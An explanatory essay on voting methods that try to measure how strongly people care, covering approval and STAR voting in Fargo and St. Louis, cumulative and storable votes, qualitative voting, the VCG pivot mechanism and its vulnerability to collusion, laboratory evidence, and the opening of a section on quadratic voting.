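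However, voters didn't always follow the candidates' advice. St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported that Jones and Butler had endorsed each other as second choices, but only 27 per cent of Butler's voters also approved Jones, while 61 per cent approved Spencer.

### Where approval and STAR voting are in use

Fargo adopted approval voting by ballot initiative in 2018, after crowded races in which candidates won with small shares of the vote. The Associated Press reported that the two winners of that year's commission race had 18 and 16.5 per cent, while the winners in 2024 had the support of 46 and 44.5 per cent of voters. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because letting voters mark more candidates raises everyone's percentage. Fargo used the system in three city elections before the state banned it in April 2025. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No.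 1297* (2025) forbids approval and ranked-choice voting for any local, state or federal office and voids local ordinances that conflict with it. Its sponsor complained that approval voting favours "vanilla" candidates who avoid hard stances.

Missouri voters approved a similar ban in November 2024, making Missouri the 11th state to prohibit ranked-choice or approval voting, according to KCUR's *Missouri passes Amendment 7 to ban ranked choice and non-citizen voting* (2024). But the amendment exempts nonpartisan city elections where an ordinance already let people vote for more than one candidate, according to the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 78* (2024). St. Louis could therefore use approval voting again four months later. The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106* (2026) puts to voters a plan to fill vacant Board of Aldermen seats using the same top-two system as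 regular elections.

STAR has had less success in public elections. Voters in Eugene, Oregon, rejected it for city elections in May 2024, with 68.3 per cent against, as Eugene Weekly (2024) reported. The campaign group STAR Voting lists many other users, including the Independent Party of Oregon, a musicians' union and the developers of the programming language Python. The city council of Astoria, Oregon, used STAR to narrow five applicants for a vacant seat to two, then appointed one of them by an ordinary vote, according to KMUN's *Astoria City Council appoints Conklin to Ward 4*. STAR Voting nevertheless says that the council was the first to elect a municipal official by STAR.

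The campaign group California Approves filed an initiative in September 2026 to use approval voting in California's primaries for state and congressional office. Its *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) cites that June's primary for governor, in which 61 candidates ran and the two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 per cent of the vote. The group says approval voting would require candidates to win "broadly, not just intensely". Requiring broad support is close to the opposite of giving more weight to people with more at stake, though it may be a good way to choose a governor. In the town that voted on ramps, the ten wheelchair users would mark "yes", their ninety neighbours would mark "no", and the ramps would lose by 90 to 10, as they did under majority rule.

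## Can a limited budget of votes show what people care about most?

With a limited budget of votes, a voter who uses more on one proposal has fewer left for the others, whereas she can give her side the top score on every rating ballot. Suppose the town that voted on ramps has ten proposals and gives each resident ten votes to divide among them. If the ninety residents who don't use wheelchairs spread their votes evenly, they cast 90 votes against the ramps. The ten wheelchair users can win by 100 to 90 if they put all their votes on the ramps, but then they have none left for other proposals, such as the library's opening hours.

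A resident can still exaggerate how much she cares about the ramps, but only by giving up influence over something else. If she cares more about the opening hours, she has no reason to exaggerate.

### Several seats in one election

*Cumulative voting* applies this idea to an election that fills several seats. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats, and may give them all to one candidate or divide them among several. The candidates with the most votes win.

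Suppose 70 voters support one party, 30 support another, and there are three seats. If voters could give each candidate only one vote, the larger party would win every seat by 70 to 30. Under cumulative voting, the smaller party's supporters can give all 90 of their votes to one candidate. The larger party's supporters have 210 votes, enough to give three candidates only 70 each, so their party cannot win all the seats. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021) explain in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation. An experiment* that a minority of *m* voters facing a majority of *M* can be sure of one of *K* seats if *m* is greater than *M*/*K*. With ten seats, the 30 voters would win three.

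Illinois elected its state House of Representatives this way from 1870 to 1980. About 10 per cent of S&P 500 companies use cumulative voting to elect their boards. Dozens of local governments in the United States also use it, often because a court imposed it after a voting-rights lawsuit. Parties have to plan their nominations, since a party that nominates too many candidates spreads its votes too thinly. In Illinois the parties worked out how many seats they could win, and their supporters normally divided their votes equally among the nominees. The totals therefore depended mostly on how many supporters each party had, and were a poor measure of how strongly those supporters felt.

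Cumulative voting also gives minority voters more reason to turn out. One comparison of similar places found minority turnout about 5 per cent higher where cumulative voting was in use. But many of those places had recently been through a lawsuit over minority representation, which could have raised turnout by itself. To separate the two effects, Casella and colleagues ran laboratory elections in which participants bore a cost to vote. In every version they tried, cumulative voting raised the minority's share of the seats and its turnout relative to the majority's.

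### Several yes-or-no decisions

The economist Alessandra Casella devised *storable votes* for groups that face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each voter has one regular vote on every proposal, plus some bonus votes to use whenever she chooses.

Suppose the five voters from the first example also have a second proposal to decide. It would be worth 30 dollars to each of the three who support the first proposal and would cost each of the two opponents 5 dollars. Majority rule passes both proposals. If each voter also gets one bonus vote, the two opponents use theirs against the first proposal, which fails by 4 votes to 3. The three supporters use theirs for the second, which passes by 6 to 2. The group gains 80 dollars, compared with 70 under majority rule.

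However, the minority won the first proposal partly because the majority could not predict its votes. The majority's three regular votes alone would have won the second proposal by 3 to 2, so if the three had known how the other two would vote, two of them could have moved their bonus votes to the first. They would then have won both proposals, by 5 to 4 and 4 to 2, and neither opponent could have changed either outcome by moving her own bonus vote.

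Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2003), in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, modelled a group in which nobody has this knowledge. Proposals come up one at a time. Each voter knows how much the current proposal matters to her, but not how much later ones will or how much any proposal matters to anyone else. Preferences are equally likely to be for or against a proposal, and they are independent across voters and proposals. After each decision, everyone sees how many votes the others have used. A voter never gains by voting against her own side, so she only has to decide how many votes to cast.

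A voter's best strategy is to cast more votes on proposals she cares about more. Suppose an extra vote would raise her chance of winning today by 10 percentage points, while saving it would be worth 5 points to her on average. If today's proposal is worth 20 points to her, the extra vote gains her only 2, so she should save it. If the proposal is worth 80, the extra vote gains her 8, so she should use it. The later value of a saved vote does not depend on how much she cares today, so with the same number of votes in hand, she never does better by casting fewer on a proposal she cares about more.

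A voter should use a bonus vote on a proposal only if the proposal is worth more to her than a certain value, called a *threshold*, and each additional vote has its own threshold. Thresholds are easy to find only in the simplest case, where two voters have two bonus votes each and decide two proposals, one after the other, each worth anything from 1 to 100 points. A voter should then use both bonus votes on the first proposal if it is worth more than 50 to her and save both if it is worth less, because the second proposal will be worth 50 on average and an extra vote is equally likely to matter on either, whatever the other voter does. Few people would work out the thresholds for a larger case during a meeting. With six voters, three proposals and three bonus votes each, for example, a voter should use one bonus vote on the first proposal if it is worth more than 54 to her, two if it is worth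 more than 64 and all three if it is worth more than 76.

### The laboratory test

To see whether this matters, Casella and colleagues recruited 182 students at Caltech and UCLA for 13 main sessions. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row, and each had as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Each student saw on a computer how many points the current proposal was worth to her and whether she was for or against it. She earned those points if the vote went her way, and the experimenters paid her for her total. In nearly every session, the students repeated this 30 times in reshuffled groups.

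The table shows how much the theory predicted each group would earn, as a percentage of what it would earn if the side with more points at stake always won.

| Group size | Coin toss | Majority rule | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 93.7 | 95.3 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 97.3 | 96.3 to 97.3 | 96.4 |
| 6 | 72.5 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 |

Storable votes help groups of two and six because these can split evenly. When they do, majority rule leaves the decision to chance, while bonus votes usually decide it in favour of the side that cares more. A group of three never splits evenly, so majority rule already does well, and bonus votes can do harm. Voters must spend all their remaining votes on the last proposal, so a voter who saved both bonus votes can outvote two people who used theirs earlier, even if she barely cares about the last proposal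 and they care a lot. With two proposals, the best equilibrium for a group of three is for everybody to cast two votes each time, which gives the same outcomes as majority rule.

Some 87 per cent of the students earned within 5 per cent of what the theory predicted for them. Storable votes did better than majority rule would have done in all but three sessions, and those three all involved groups of three.

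The students did well because they nearly always cast more votes when they had more at stake, and a voter loses little by getting the thresholds slightly wrong. Random voting would have earned them much less. In the simplest case they should have used either both bonus votes or neither, but the typical student used none below about 37 points, one above that, and both only from around 60 or 70. Splitting the bonus votes even helped. If each member of a pair uses one bonus vote from 33 points and two from 66, together they can expect 94.4 per cent of the maximum, against 93.7 per cent in equilibrium, although either could gain by changing strategy alone.

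Larger groups with an odd number of voters can also gain, provided that the bonus vote doesn't weigh too much. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied a version in which voters know from the start how much they care about every proposal, and each has a single bonus vote. In one equilibrium, everyone uses it on the proposal she cares about most. With *n* voters and *T* proposals, some weight for the bonus vote is then certain to improve on majority rule if

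strongest value / average value > *T*(*n* + 1) / (*T*(*n* − 1) + 2).

The strongest value is the expected worth to a voter of her most important proposal. If there are three proposals, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the strongest averages 75 and the overall average is 50, so the left side is 1.5. With three voters, the right side is also 1.5, so the condition just fails. With five voters, the right side falls to about 1.29, so the condition holds.

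The gains in these models are only a few percentage points, but the models treat both sides of every question as equally intense on average. A minority that feels more strongly than the majority should gain more. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (2008), Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues asked voters in Columbia University's 2006 student elections which contest they would have used a bonus vote on, then simulated many elections from the answers. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it won at least one contest in 15 to 30 per cent of the simulations, and when it won, total welfare rose 85 to 95 per cent of the time. When both sides felt equally strongly, the benefit was smaller and less certain. Because the bonus vote was hypothetical, though, the students had no reason to think about where it would do most good.

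### Matching claims to expected frequencies

A budget can also directly limit how often people claim to feel strongly. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) assumes that a group faces many similar decisions and that everyone knows how often each member can be expected to feel strongly. The paper's rule requires each person's reports to match those frequencies.

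In the simplest example, two people vote on a series of proposals, and each person is equally likely to be strongly for, mildly for, mildly against or strongly against each one. If they disagree about a single proposal, the only fair rule is to toss a coin, because both would claim to feel strongly if that helped. But suppose there are 100 proposals and each person must give each of the four answers exactly 25 times. When they disagree, the group sides with whoever reports the stronger preference. A voter who calls a mild preference strong must now call a strong one mild, so she wins more often where she cares little and less often where she cares a lot.

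She cannot always be honest, because she may strongly favour 28 proposals and have to understate her support for three of them. But according to Jackson and Sonnenschein, the share of decisions on which people must misreport shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would cut it to about a tenth.

Their theorem covers much more than voting. It applies to any group decision rule for which no alternative would make one member better off on average without making another worse off. With enough decisions, rationing members' reports produces results arbitrarily close to that rule's without any payments, and the most that a coalition can gain by coordinating its reports approaches zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later found that the original definition of near-honesty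 was slightly too strict, but the theorem holds with a looser one.

The assumptions are harder to satisfy. Each member's feelings about a decision must be independent of other members' feelings and of their own feelings about other decisions, which is hardly true of voters in lasting political parties. Somebody must also know in advance how often each person will feel strongly. If the town assumed that wheelchair users feel strongly about a tenth of its proposals, but they actually felt strongly about a third, they would have to describe most of their strong preferences as mild.

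### Spreading the votes all at once

*Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) proposed a scheme that doesn't require this information. Each voter gets the same number of votes and distributes them all at once over a fixed list of proposals. In one example, a new manager wants to change a family firm's logo and its main product, and the family opposes both changes. The manager cares more about the product, while the family cares more about the logo, which an ancestor designed. Negotiations stall because each side sees any concession as a loss. With equal numbers of votes, the manager puts all of his on the product and the family puts all of theirs on the logo, so the product changes and the logo stays.

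Legislators who trade votes can reach similar bargains, but each needs a partner who wants the opposite trade and will keep a promise. Under qualitative voting, a voter moves her own votes from one issue to another. Hortala-Vallve compares this to the advantage of money over barter.

He also asked whether any other rule could do better. In his model there are two proposals, and each is worth either 1 or some smaller amount to each voter. With two voters, he proves that no rule without payments does better on average if it gives people reason to be honest and treats all voters and proposals alike. With three voters, the same is true if the smaller amount is less than a third. If it is more than a half, majority rule is best, because two people with mild preferences then have more at stake together than one person with a strong preference. Ties must go to the side with more voters, because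 majority rule would do better if a coin toss settled them.

These ballots measure strength of preference only roughly, though. A voter who cares slightly more about one proposal puts all her votes on it, just as she would if she cared about nothing else. This happens partly because her tenth vote on a proposal uses no more of her budget than her first, whereas under quadratic voting it would use more.

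### Voters who can predict each other

The proofs assume that voters know little about what the others want. In the town with ten proposals, the ramps passed by 100 to 90 because the ninety opponents spread their votes evenly. If the opponents had expected this, eleven of them could each have moved one vote from another question to defeat the ramps by 101 to 100. And if the wheelchair users had expected that, they would have done better to spend their votes on something they could win, which would have made it look as if the ramps hardly mattered to them.

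Voters who know each other's preferences try not to use votes on issues they will lose, or more votes than they need on issues they will win. But when one side wins by a single vote, its opponents have a reason to add another, and Hortala-Vallve shows that there may be no set of fixed plans that every voter wants to stick to. Majority rule between two options doesn't have this problem, because it is strategyproof. Budgets should therefore work better for a committee with varied and unpredictable business than for a legislature where everyone knows which side will win.

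### Who sets the agenda

A chair who decides only the order of business seems to gain little. Casella examined whether a chair could get other members to use up their bonus votes before her favourite proposal came up. In theory, she can gain slightly by making her habits known. For example, if she never puts her top priority first, the others know she will save her bonus vote for a later proposal, and they may avoid competing with it.

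In laboratory groups of three and four, the other members didn't pick up such signals, and the chair's earnings differed from theirs by less than 1 per cent. Almost 70 per cent of participants used their bonus vote on their top priority more than nine times out of ten. Compared with majority rule, groups of four still did clearly better, and groups of three did about the same.

A chair who can choose the proposals is probably more dangerous. Suppose the chair of the five-voter group supports the first proposal, which the two opponents defeated by 4 to 3. She adds a third proposal that would cost each opponent 50 dollars and be worth 1 dollar to each of the three supporters. The opponents now use their bonus votes to defeat the new proposal by 4 to 3, and the first proposal passes by 3 to 2. Under majority rule, adding a proposal would not have affected the first. Casella left this power for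 later work, although her preliminary view was that it might not change her conclusions much. Hortala-Vallve was more worried, and thought his scheme best suited to lists that nobody can manipulate, such as the property to be divided in a divorce, or lists that enough of the voters have agreed on beforehand.

### Caring about everything

Even with a fair agenda and honest voters, equal vote budgets show how much each person cares about one proposal compared with another (*relative* intensity), but not how much they care about each proposal on a scale that applies to everyone (*absolute* intensity).

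Suppose instead that the second proposal would cost each of the two opponents 30 dollars and be worth 5 dollars to each of the three supporters. The efficient outcome would be to reject both. But the opponents would use their bonus votes against the second proposal, where they have more to lose, and the supporters would use theirs for the first, where they have more to gain. The second would fail by 4 to 3, but the first would pass by 6 to 2 and leave the group 10 dollars worse off. The opponents care twice as much as the supporters about the first proposal, but they would have used their bonus votes on the second, which they care about even more.

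Suppose the opponents would lose only 20 cents from the first proposal and 30 cents from the second. They would vote the same way, and the second proposal would still fail by 4 to 3, although it would have gained the supporters 15 dollars and cost the opponents 60 cents. The 100 points that Casella and Sanchez gave each Californian have the same limitation.

More bonus votes or a better-designed ballot cannot give extra influence to someone who cares more than others about every proposal. Hortala-Vallve proves that, for two proposals and any number of voters, a rule without payments that treats all voters alike, treats both proposals alike and keeps people honest must give the same influence to someone who cares a great deal about both proposals as to someone who cares a little about both. Both people want the best possible chance of winning both, so if reporting strong feelings improved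 that chance, the person with mild feelings would report them too, unless she had to give up something besides votes, such as money.

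## Can payments make people report their true valuations?

When the five voters just wrote down dollar figures, they had reason to exaggerate, because it cost them nothing. Under a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, voters still write down figures and the larger total still wins, but payments remove the reason to exaggerate. In the best-known version, the *pivot mechanism*, each voter pays the net loss that her report causes the others. If her report doesn't change the outcome, she pays nothing.

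Suppose all five voters report honestly, so the proposal fails by 40 dollars to 30. If either opponent had not voted, it would have passed by 30 to 20. Each opponent is therefore pivotal and pays 10 dollars, the net amount the other four lose because of her vote. She still comes out ahead, since she pays 10 dollars to avoid a loss of 20. The supporters do not change the outcome, so they pay nothing.

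If a supporter writes 25 instead of 10, the proposal passes by 45 to 40. Without her it would have failed by 40 to 20, so she pays 20 dollars for something worth 10 to her. Understating doesn't help either. If an opponent writes 15 instead of 20, the proposal still fails and she still pays 10 dollars, because her payment depends on what the others wrote. If she writes 5, the proposal passes by 30 to 25, and she loses the 20 dollars that defeating it was worth to her instead of paying 10.

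### Why honesty is always a best report

The same reasoning works for any number of voters and options. For one particular voter, let *v*(*k*) be the true value to her of option *k*, *r*(*k*) the value she reports, and *O*(*k*) the total value that everyone else reports for it. The group chooses the option with the largest *r*(*k*) + *O*(*k*). Call this winner *w*. Without her, the group would have chosen the option with the largest *O*(*k*). Call that largest total *M*. Her payment is the amount by which her report lowers the others' total:

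payment = *M* − *O*(*w*)

Her net benefit is the value of the winner minus this payment:

*v*(*w*) + *O*(*w*) − *M*

She cannot affect *M*, so she wants the group to choose the option with the largest *v*(*k*) + *O*(*k*). The group chooses the option with the largest *r*(*k*) + *O*(*k*). If she reports honestly, the two sums are the same for every option, so no other report can do better for her. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so the rule is strategyproof. If everyone is honest, the outcome is also efficient.

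Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example with three voters and three options, with values in dollars:

| Voter | A | B | C | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | |

Majority rule produces a cycle here, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Totals of the reported values cannot form a cycle, and A wins with the highest total. Without voter 1, C would have won by 70 to A's 40, so voter 1 pays 30 dollars. Voter 3 likes C best, but her report still helps her, because without it B would have won by 80 to A's 50. She pays 30 dollars to get A, which is worth 40 dollars to her, instead of B, which is worth nothing to her.

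### From auctions to public goods

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people could always gain by hiding how much they wanted a public good. His argument persuaded many economists that looking for a solution was pointless, according to *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016).

The solution came from work on auctions and markets. In 1961 William Vickrey described a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at 100 dollars has no reason to bid 120, because the extra 20 changes the result only if someone else bids between 100 and 120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. With two bidders, this auction is the pivot mechanism applied to who gets the painting. Vickrey also proposed paying sellers and charging buyers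 in a market according to their effect on everyone else, but he saw that the government would lose money and found no way to prevent this.

Edward Clarke, a doctoral student, applied the idea to public goods in 1971. Tideman (2013) recalls in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* that Gordon Tullock did not understand Clarke's dense paper but accepted it for the journal *Public Choice* because it would be important if it was right. Theodore Groves started from a different problem, how to motivate a team, and proposed promising each member the full benefit of the team's output. In 1975 he and a colleague, Loeb, published the same rule as Clarke without knowing of Clarke's work. Tideman and Tullock then gave the payment its usual name, the *Clarke tax*, and explained the rule to a wider audience.

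Groves also found a family of such rules. The proof of honesty still holds if we replace *M* with any other amount the voter cannot affect. If that amount is zero, everybody receives the total that the others report for the winning option. In the five-voter example, each supporter would receive 40 dollars and each opponent 20, so somebody would have to pay out 160 dollars in total. Under Clarke's choice of *M*, by contrast, nobody receives money, and an honest voter never pays more than her side's victory is worth to her.

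### Why other payments don't work

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves had found all the rules that are both efficient and strategyproof. The five-voter example shows why. If two of an opponent's possible reports led to the same outcome at different prices, with the other four voters' reports fixed, she would always choose the cheaper one, whether or not it was true. So under a strategyproof rule she must face just two prices, one if the proposal fails and one if it passes.

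The other four report 30 dollars for passing and 20 for failing, so the proposal should fail only if she gains more than 10 dollars from its failure. If she paid only 8 dollars more when it failed than when it passed, she would want to defeat it even if she gained 9 from its failure. If she paid 12 dollars more, she would let it pass even if she gained 11 from its failure. The difference must therefore be exactly 10, the net loss to the others. The payment rules that meet this condition are exactly the Groves rules, which can also add the same sum to both prices, as long as that sum depends only on the others' reports.

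Holmstrom (1979) showed in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that this remains true when only some preferences are possible, provided they are smoothly connected. Gaps between the possible preferences can allow more choice of payments. For example, if the opponent could have only 5 or 20 dollars at stake, any payment difference from 5 to 20 dollars would keep her honest.

These results also assume that money enters utility linearly, meaning that a voter's benefit is the value of the outcome minus her payment, and that this value doesn't depend on how much money she has left. Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay 22 dollars to get B instead of C and 32 to get A instead of B, but only 50 to get A instead of C, because paying the first 22 would leave her poorer. She cannot express this by giving each option a single figure. Asking about each pair separately can bring back the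 cycles that occur under majority rule. If a second voter would pay 31 dollars to get B instead of A, 21 to get C instead of B, and 51 to get C instead of A, then A beats B by 32 to 31, B beats C by 22 to 21, and C beats A by 51 to 50. Tideman and Tullock would therefore have voters give one figure per option and approximate as best they can. The approximation seems harmless for small sums, though adding up dollars still gives rich people's wishes more weight.

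### What happens to the money

In the five-voter example, the two opponents pay 20 dollars in total. Sharing that money equally among the voters, at 4 dollars each, would give a supporter who expects to lose a reason to exaggerate. If the supporter wrote 15 instead of 10, the proposal would still fail, by 40 to 35, but each opponent would pay 15 dollars, and everyone's share would rise from 4 dollars to 6.

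Tideman and Tullock say that the group must waste the money or give it to people who don't vote in order to keep everybody honest. They suggest that two communities could swap what they collect. If the five voters destroyed the 20 dollars, they would be worse off than under majority rule, which cost them only 10. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, notes that the money destroyed can often exceed the improvement over a simple vote.

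The economist Martin Bailey proposed a partial remedy in 1997. Each voter would receive a fraction of what the group would have collected if she had been absent, an amount she cannot influence. According to Tideman and Plassmann, this will generally leave a surplus or a deficit, though probably a tiny one. Bailey's refunds wouldn't help the five voters, because if any one of them were absent, none of the other four would have to pay and there would be nothing to refund.

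No refund can solve the problem completely. In 1980 Mark Walker showed that no efficient rule can both make honest reporting best for every voter and guarantee that payments balance. An example with two voters, each with 10 dollars at stake, shows why. Under any Groves rule, each voter pays a sum she cannot affect, minus the value the other voter reports for the winning option. For the payments to cancel out, the two sums before subtraction must add up to the winning option's total value, which is 20 dollars if the voters agree and 10 if they disagree.

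Suppose the first voter's sum is *a* when the second voter is for the proposal and *b* when the second is against it. The second voter's sum is *c* when the first is for it and *d* when the first is against it. If both are for it, *a* + *c* must be 20, and if both are against it, *b* + *d* must be 20, so the four sums add up to 40. But the two cases in which the voters disagree require *b* + *c* = 10 and *a* + *d* = 10, so the same four sums would also have to add up to 20, which is impossible.

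The waste matters much less in a large group. In a vote between two options, probably no single voter is pivotal, so nobody pays. If the question is how much to spend, each voter can change the amount only slightly, so each pays little. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans voted this way on the annual federal budget, the Clarke taxes would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. They also thought that sharing the money equally would barely distort anyone's incentives in a group of more than about 100.

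### Two people can get their way for nothing

Collusion is a more serious problem, because a large group is no safer from it. Suppose two of the three supporters agree to write 100 dollars each. The proposal passes 210 to 40. If either vote were removed, it would still pass 110 to 40, so neither supporter is pivotal and both pay nothing. An opponent acting alone would have to write more than 190 dollars to reverse the result, and would then pay 190 to avoid a loss of 20.

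One supporter can do the same with a sybil identity, by registering under a second name and writing 100 on both ballots. Neither identity is then pivotal. Under majority rule, an opponent needed two extra names to overturn a 3–2 vote, and would need many more in a larger group. Under the pivot mechanism, one extra name can be enough in a group of any size. In the town that voted on ramps, any two of the ninety opponents could write 10,000 dollars each and block the ramps for free, although each had only 20 dollars at stake.

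The trick can go wrong if the other side tries it too. Suppose two supporters write 1,500 dollars each and two opponents write 1,000 each. The proposal passes by 3,010 to 2,000. If either of those supporters had not voted, it would have failed by 2,000 to 1,510, so each owes the 490-dollar difference for a benefit worth 10 dollars.

A cap on reports helps only a little. Suppose nobody in the five-voter group could write more than 20 dollars. If two supporters wrote 20, the proposal would pass by 50 to 40, but each would be pivotal and pay 10, so they would gain nothing. If all three supporters wrote 20, the proposal would pass by 60 to 40 and nobody would pay. Weyl points out that a cap either leaves the rule open to manipulation by slightly larger groups or prevents people with unusually strong preferences from reporting them in full.

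Tideman and Tullock admitted that coalitions could distort the result, but suspected that the pivot mechanism was less vulnerable than most voting methods, especially when a group decides many things at once. This is hard to believe, because two people can defeat the mechanism at no cost, although they do need to coordinate. Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011) found little collusion in laboratory groups that could not communicate, even though all participants knew one another's preferences and had a simple way to collude. Participants who could talk did collude, and did so more over time.

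### Charging for the expected loss

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, showed how to balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. Under their *expected externality mechanism*, a voter pays the average loss her report would cause the others, given what everyone believes about the others' values, instead of the actual loss.

Suppose one opponent would lose 20 dollars if the proposal passed, and everyone agrees that without her there are four equally likely results: the proposal fails by 10 dollars, or passes by 10, 30 or 50. If she honestly reports 20, she changes the outcome only when the proposal would have passed by 10, and the others then lose 10. Because this has a one-in-four chance of happening, she is charged a quarter of that loss, 2.50, whatever the actual result. If she reports 35 instead, she also changes the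 outcome when the proposal would have passed by 30, so her charge rises to 10. She pays 7.50 more for a one-in-four chance of avoiding a loss of 20, which is worth only 5.

Since her charge depends only on her own report, the group can divide it among the other four voters. Her share of their charges depends only on their reports, so it gives her no reason to lie. Everything the group collects goes back to its members.

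But honesty is now only an equilibrium, meaning that it is a voter's best choice if the others are honest and she shares the beliefs used to set the charges. If she privately thought there was an even chance that the proposal would pass by 30 without her, she would exaggerate, because the extra 7.50 would buy something worth 10 to her. Tideman and Plassmann consider this need for shared beliefs the rule's major shortcoming.

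Weyl adds that the rule is also open to collusion in a large group where one side is clearly expected to win. Suppose everyone expects a proposal to win by about 900,000 dollars, and two opponents each report a loss of 600,000 dollars. Neither report is likely to change the outcome alone, so each opponent is charged very little, but the two reports together defeat the proposal.

### Do people tell the truth?

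Even without collusion, people may not realise that honesty is their best choice. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) tested this with groups of five or ten, giving each participant a positive or negative value for a project. Participants knew their own values and heard an explanation of the rule. Fewer than 10 per cent of reports were truthful, and 13 of 20 participants never reported their true value. The misreports cost the groups much more than the researchers had expected, and the researchers could not say why people made them.

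Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, suggested that this happens because some dishonest reports do just as well as the truth in any particular situation. The opponent in the five-voter example gets the same result, at the same price, whether she writes 11, 20 or 500. Someone who learns by trial and error may therefore never discover that only the truthful report is best in every situation. When Kawagoe and Mori gave participants tables of their possible earnings as well as an explanation of the rule, the share of truthful reports rose from 16 to 47 per cent.

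If this explanation is right, people should be more honest when every lie lowers their payoff. That can happen when a group chooses how much to spend, because even a small misreport changes the amount. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) describes a test by Cason and colleagues in which both members of a pair were truthful 81 per cent of the time under such a rule, compared with about half the time under the pivot mechanism. Healy's own experiment compared five ways of paying for a public good over repeated rounds. Half of the decisions under the VCG rule were truthful, and most of the others were close to reports that earned the person as much as the truth would have. The VCG rule was still the most efficient of the five.

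However, a lie that never reduces the liar's earnings can still reduce other people's. In *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) had pairs of students in Tokyo decide whether to build a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. If both were honest, they built it and split the cost equally, and the second student paid a Clarke tax of 1, which wasted half of their combined gain of 2. But the first student could report 8 instead of 9 without ever earning less, and did so in 224 of 400 rounds. That raised the second student's tax to 2, which eliminated the combined gain.

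The students saw only tables of earnings and no explanation of the rule. Those with the lower value chose an honest report, or one that was just as good for them, 74 per cent of the time, and those with the higher value did so 82 per cent of the time. Other pairs used a simpler method, in which each student offered a contribution and got it back if the two offers didn't cover the cost. These pairs kept more of the gain. Homma and colleagues first reported that the pivot mechanism led to the right decision more often, but the published version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, found no significant difference. The simpler method had an advantage here because each student knew exactly what the project was worth to the other, which members of a large group wouldn't know.

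### Why governments have hardly used it

Weyl, who favours quadratic voting, writes that VCG has almost never been used for collective decisions. Besides collusion and waste, he mentions that people might not be able to pay. Someone with 1,000 dollars in the bank could report a value of a million, knowing that she would probably not be pivotal and could declare bankruptcy if she was. To prevent this, the government would have to make everyone deposit the full amount they reported. Each wheelchair user would need 500 dollars in cash just to report what the ramps were worth to her. The government would also have to keep its promise not to spend the payments on the voters.

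People who lose get no compensation either, because anyone who expected to lose could then exaggerate their loss to get more. Tideman and Tullock give the example of a proposal to replace someone's house with a park. If the neighbours report a larger total gain than the owner's loss, she loses her home. They note that majority rule has the same defect and that a constitution could require fair compensation for such proposals. They also concede that in a large electorate people would have little reason to vote, let alone to work out an exact figure.

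Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, reported on the rule's use outside the laboratory, in groups of 10 to 60 people. Participants found it rather time-consuming but not otherwise difficult. The result differed from that of majority rule in about a tenth of decisions, and efficiency improved by only 2.25 per cent. As with the Californian propositions, the side with more people usually also had more at stake. Many participants liked being able to show how much they cared, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

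## Why should votes cost the square of their number?

The pivot mechanism bases each voter's payment on how her report affected the others, so two people who coordinate can get the outcome they want without paying anything. *Quadratic voting (QV)* uses a fixed price list instead. Each voter buys as many votes as she likes, for or against a proposal, and pays the square of that number whether or not her votes change the outcome. The side with more votes wins.

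| Votes bought | Total price | Price of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Voters can buy votes with money or with *voice credits*, which every voter receives in equal number and can spend only on votes. The theory is simplest with money.

### How many votes a person buys

Suppose each of the five voters expects each vote she buys to raise her side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A supporter has 10 dollars at stake, so each vote is worth 2 dollars to her. Her first vote costs 1 dollar and a second would cost 3 more, so she buys one. An opponent has 20 dollars at stake, so each vote is worth 4 dollars to her. She buys a second vote for 3 dollars but not a third for 5. The supporters buy three votes in total and the opponents buy four, so the proposal fails, which is the efficient outcome.

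This works because the price of the last vote rises in step with the number of votes. If voters can buy fractions of a vote, someone who already has *v* votes pays for a little more at a rate of 2*v* per vote, the derivative of *v*². Let *u* be her value and *p* the amount by which one more vote raises her side's chance of winning. She keeps buying until the cost of a further vote equals its benefit:

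2*v* = *pu*, so *v* = (*p*/2) × *u*

As long as *p* is the same for everyone, each voter buys votes in proportion to her value, so the two sides' votes are in the same ratio as their total values, 30 to 40. If everyone thought a vote raised the chance of winning by only 2 points, they would all buy a tenth as many votes and the proposal would still fail.

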